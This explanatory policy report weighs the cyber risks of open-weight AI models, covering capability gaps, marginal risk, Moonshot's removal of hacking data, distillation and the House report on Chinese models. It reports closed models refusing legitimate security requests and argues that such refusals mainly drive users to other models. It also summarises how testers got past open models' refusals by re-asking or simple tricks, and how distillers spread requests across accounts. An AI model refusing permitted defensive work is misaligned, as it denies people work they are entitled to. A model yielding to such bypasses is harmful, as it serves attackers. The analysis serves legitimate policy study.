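Downloadable models still refuse some requests, but these refusals are easy to get past. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past this by asking again. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. People can also train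 the refusals away, which costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

A licence can restrict what people do with a model's weights. Companies with lawyers will probably obey it, but criminals won't. Kimi K3 came with a restrictive licence, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking than Kimi K3, came with the permissive MIT licence.

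Hardware costs limit who can run the largest models privately. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just holding them in memory would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $450,000 at $25,000 a chip. Renting is far cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

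The remaining limit is what the developer left out of training, which Moonshot tried to use with Kimi K3's successor.

### Marginal risk, and what to compare a model with

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing one model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify who might cause which harm, and how they would do it.
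2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A review of seven earlier studies of misuse found six incomplete. Those six left out steps needed to show that open weights increased the danger, though the omissions don't prove the studies wrong.

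Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because someone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone, where nobody could intervene.

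How much a new open-weight model helps an attacker depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success with a search engine, 0.5% with last year's best open-weight model, 0.8% with today's best closed model, whose safeguards sometimes stop them, and 1% with the new model. With these invented figures, the new model makes success ten times as likely as with the search engine, twice as likely as with last year's model, and 1.25 times as likely as with the closed model. A critic could correctly quote the first of these comparisons, and the developer could correctly quote the last.

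Comparing AI models with a search engine is a good way to measure how much AI has changed the risk overall. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what attackers would otherwise use, including models that its rivals are about to release. But if ten successive releases each raise the risk by 25%, the risk ends up more than nine times as high, even though every developer can say that its own model added little.

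Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one is useful only if the closed model's safeguards work. Grok, for instance, was a closed service, but it had very weak limits on sexual images.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open release has usually done more good than harm, but argue that some highly capable future models could be dangerous enough for the harm to outweigh the good. They recommend that developers withhold the weights of those models, at least at first, and look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness.

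Kapoor and colleagues considered Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks incomplete. Their criticism was reasonable in early 2024, when they knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open-weight model. But a developer that waits for firm evidence of added risk may get it only after publishing the weights, when it is too late to withdraw them. This is a strong reason for caution if a model is well ahead of anything people can download, but a much weaker one if it only matches what is already available.

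### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days by then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

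Other estimates of the gap in general ability are somewhat larger. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on questions like those in the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

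AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months before. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

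| What the estimate measures | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | The most capable at the time | 4 months on average |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
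| Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |

The House committee concluded from GLM-5.3 that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That is true of building exploits, but Barry's broader index still puts the model at least six months behind. Carrying out a whole attack also seems harder for open-weight models than building a single exploit. TechInformed reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

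These estimates don't cover biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The estimates also compare open-weight models with closed models that companies have announced, so the gap to the best unreleased models is larger. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra after five to seven months, people will first be able to download a model with similar hacking abilities between February and April 2027. But Astra was an unusually large advance and might take longer to match.

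### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing its weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

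| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. With the data left in, the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points, and removing it prevented only about a sixth of that rise.

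Exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding code, so a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking too. Moonshot might have lowered the score further by removing more material, but at some point that would have made the model worse at the programming its customers want.

Moonshot may also have made its cuts too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot made the cuts only during later training, the model would have kept what the base had already learned about hacking. Filtering the data from the beginning might work better.

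The difference is small for an attacker with several targets. If the test scores applied to real flaws and each attempt were independent, an attacker with two suitable flaws would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one with the released model and a 99% chance with the uncut one. The cuts did achieve Moonshot's stated aim, though, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and so added little to what hackers could already download.

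Removing training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it, though plenty of material on hacking is online. Removal may work better for some biological knowledge, which is more specialised and less closely connected to the skills most customers need, but Moonshot's experiment can't show whether it does.

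### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can catch up with a competitor faster through a technique called distillation. The developer sends the competitor's closed model a large number of requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never gets the closed model's weights, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The House committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was an illegal copy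 of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

Copying probably doesn't explain everything. Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, who now works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance couldn't "be explained away by distillation". His remark is more convincing because OpenAI would benefit if people attributed its rivals' success to copying. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos, so Z.ai would have had difficulty collecting its outputs. Z.ai may have copied other models, or made most of the progress itself.

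To prevent copying, companies cap requests, check customers' identities and close accounts that seem to be working together. They can also hide a model's full written reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. But a large operation can spread its requests across many accounts. If it sent ten million requests through 24,000 accounts, each account would send about 417, which an ordinary programmer might send in a few weeks.

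Restricting a new model limits how many people can collect its outputs to train a copy, which is a reason to restrict it even if its direct users are harmless. Because models can be copied this way, how long the leading companies stay ahead depends partly on how well they guard their interfaces.

### What people gain from open weights

Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including studying how a model computes its answers. They also need a fixed copy to repeat an experiment, because companies regularly retire closed models. AISI, which warns about the risks of open-weight models, uses them in its own research. But Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers studying where a model's biases come from also need the training data, which most developers don't publish.

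Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records elsewhere, and nobody can switch the model off, whereas Fable's customers lost access in June. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal. Cheap models that companies can adapt increase competition among the businesses that build on them, but much less among chip makers.

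Many of these benefits don't require the most capable models. A rule against publishing the weights of models that can break into a defended network wouldn't affect a phone app that recognises diseased leaves. But defenders sometimes need a very capable model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, because closed models wouldn't help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar case in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests.

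Z.ai used this argument to defend releasing GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. As a precaution, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, but attackers could remove the safeguards once the weights were public.

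Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to use during an attack, while most hospitals have to wait for a supplier.

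### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that these versions handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. It found no allegation that the companies had broken the law.

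The chairmen compare these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. They warn that removing the models could also take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their recommendations include developing competitive American models, tracking which models organisations use and penalising illicit copying.

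The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can replace a model without replacing physical equipment, and China's government can't withdraw weights that an American company has already downloaded. But companies can lose track of where they have used a model, especially if someone has adapted and renamed it. They could also come to depend on future versions, which China might withhold. The chairmen's concern that a model could behave in ways that ordinary tests miss applies even when it runs on American servers.

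Limits on American companies would do little to stop misuse, because criminals can ignore them. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Better American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China, but attackers could download those too.

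### Does restriction buy useful time?

Some people conclude that restricting closed models is futile when open-weight models exist, because attackers will download what they need while honest people put up with refusals. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. The argument is largely correct for abilities that are already available to download. If a closed model refuses to scan a user's own code for common flaws and GLM-5.2 will do it, the refusal mainly leads the user to switch to GLM-5.2.

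The other conclusion is that restriction gives defenders time. Until late August, attackers had no open-weight model that could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. AISI describes such a gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap was shorter than Anthropic expected in June, when it predicted that other companies would take another 6 to 12 months to produce comparable models. If it takes four and a half months to confirm a flaw, patch it and update the software everywhere, only flaws that defenders found in roughly the first week after Mythos Preview's announcement would have been fixed everywhere before GLM-5.3 arrived. Organisations that could repair and update their own software quickly benefited much more.

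Defenders can also use the time to change how they work. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Software makers that shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it will be better protected against both this open-weight model and the next.

Some people doubt the danger was great enough to justify a head start. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this evidence against banning open-weight models. It is some evidence, but investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran privately, and a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced.

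Delaying access matters most for the abilities that open-weight models are furthest from matching, such as reliably breaking into a hardened network. Developers could therefore keep strict limits on those abilities and relax them as open-weight models catch up, in line with the strategy of differential access. This requires regular testing of open-weight models, for which governments can't rely on company reviews alone. The Next Web reports that the US government's voluntary review didn't appear to cover open-weight models.
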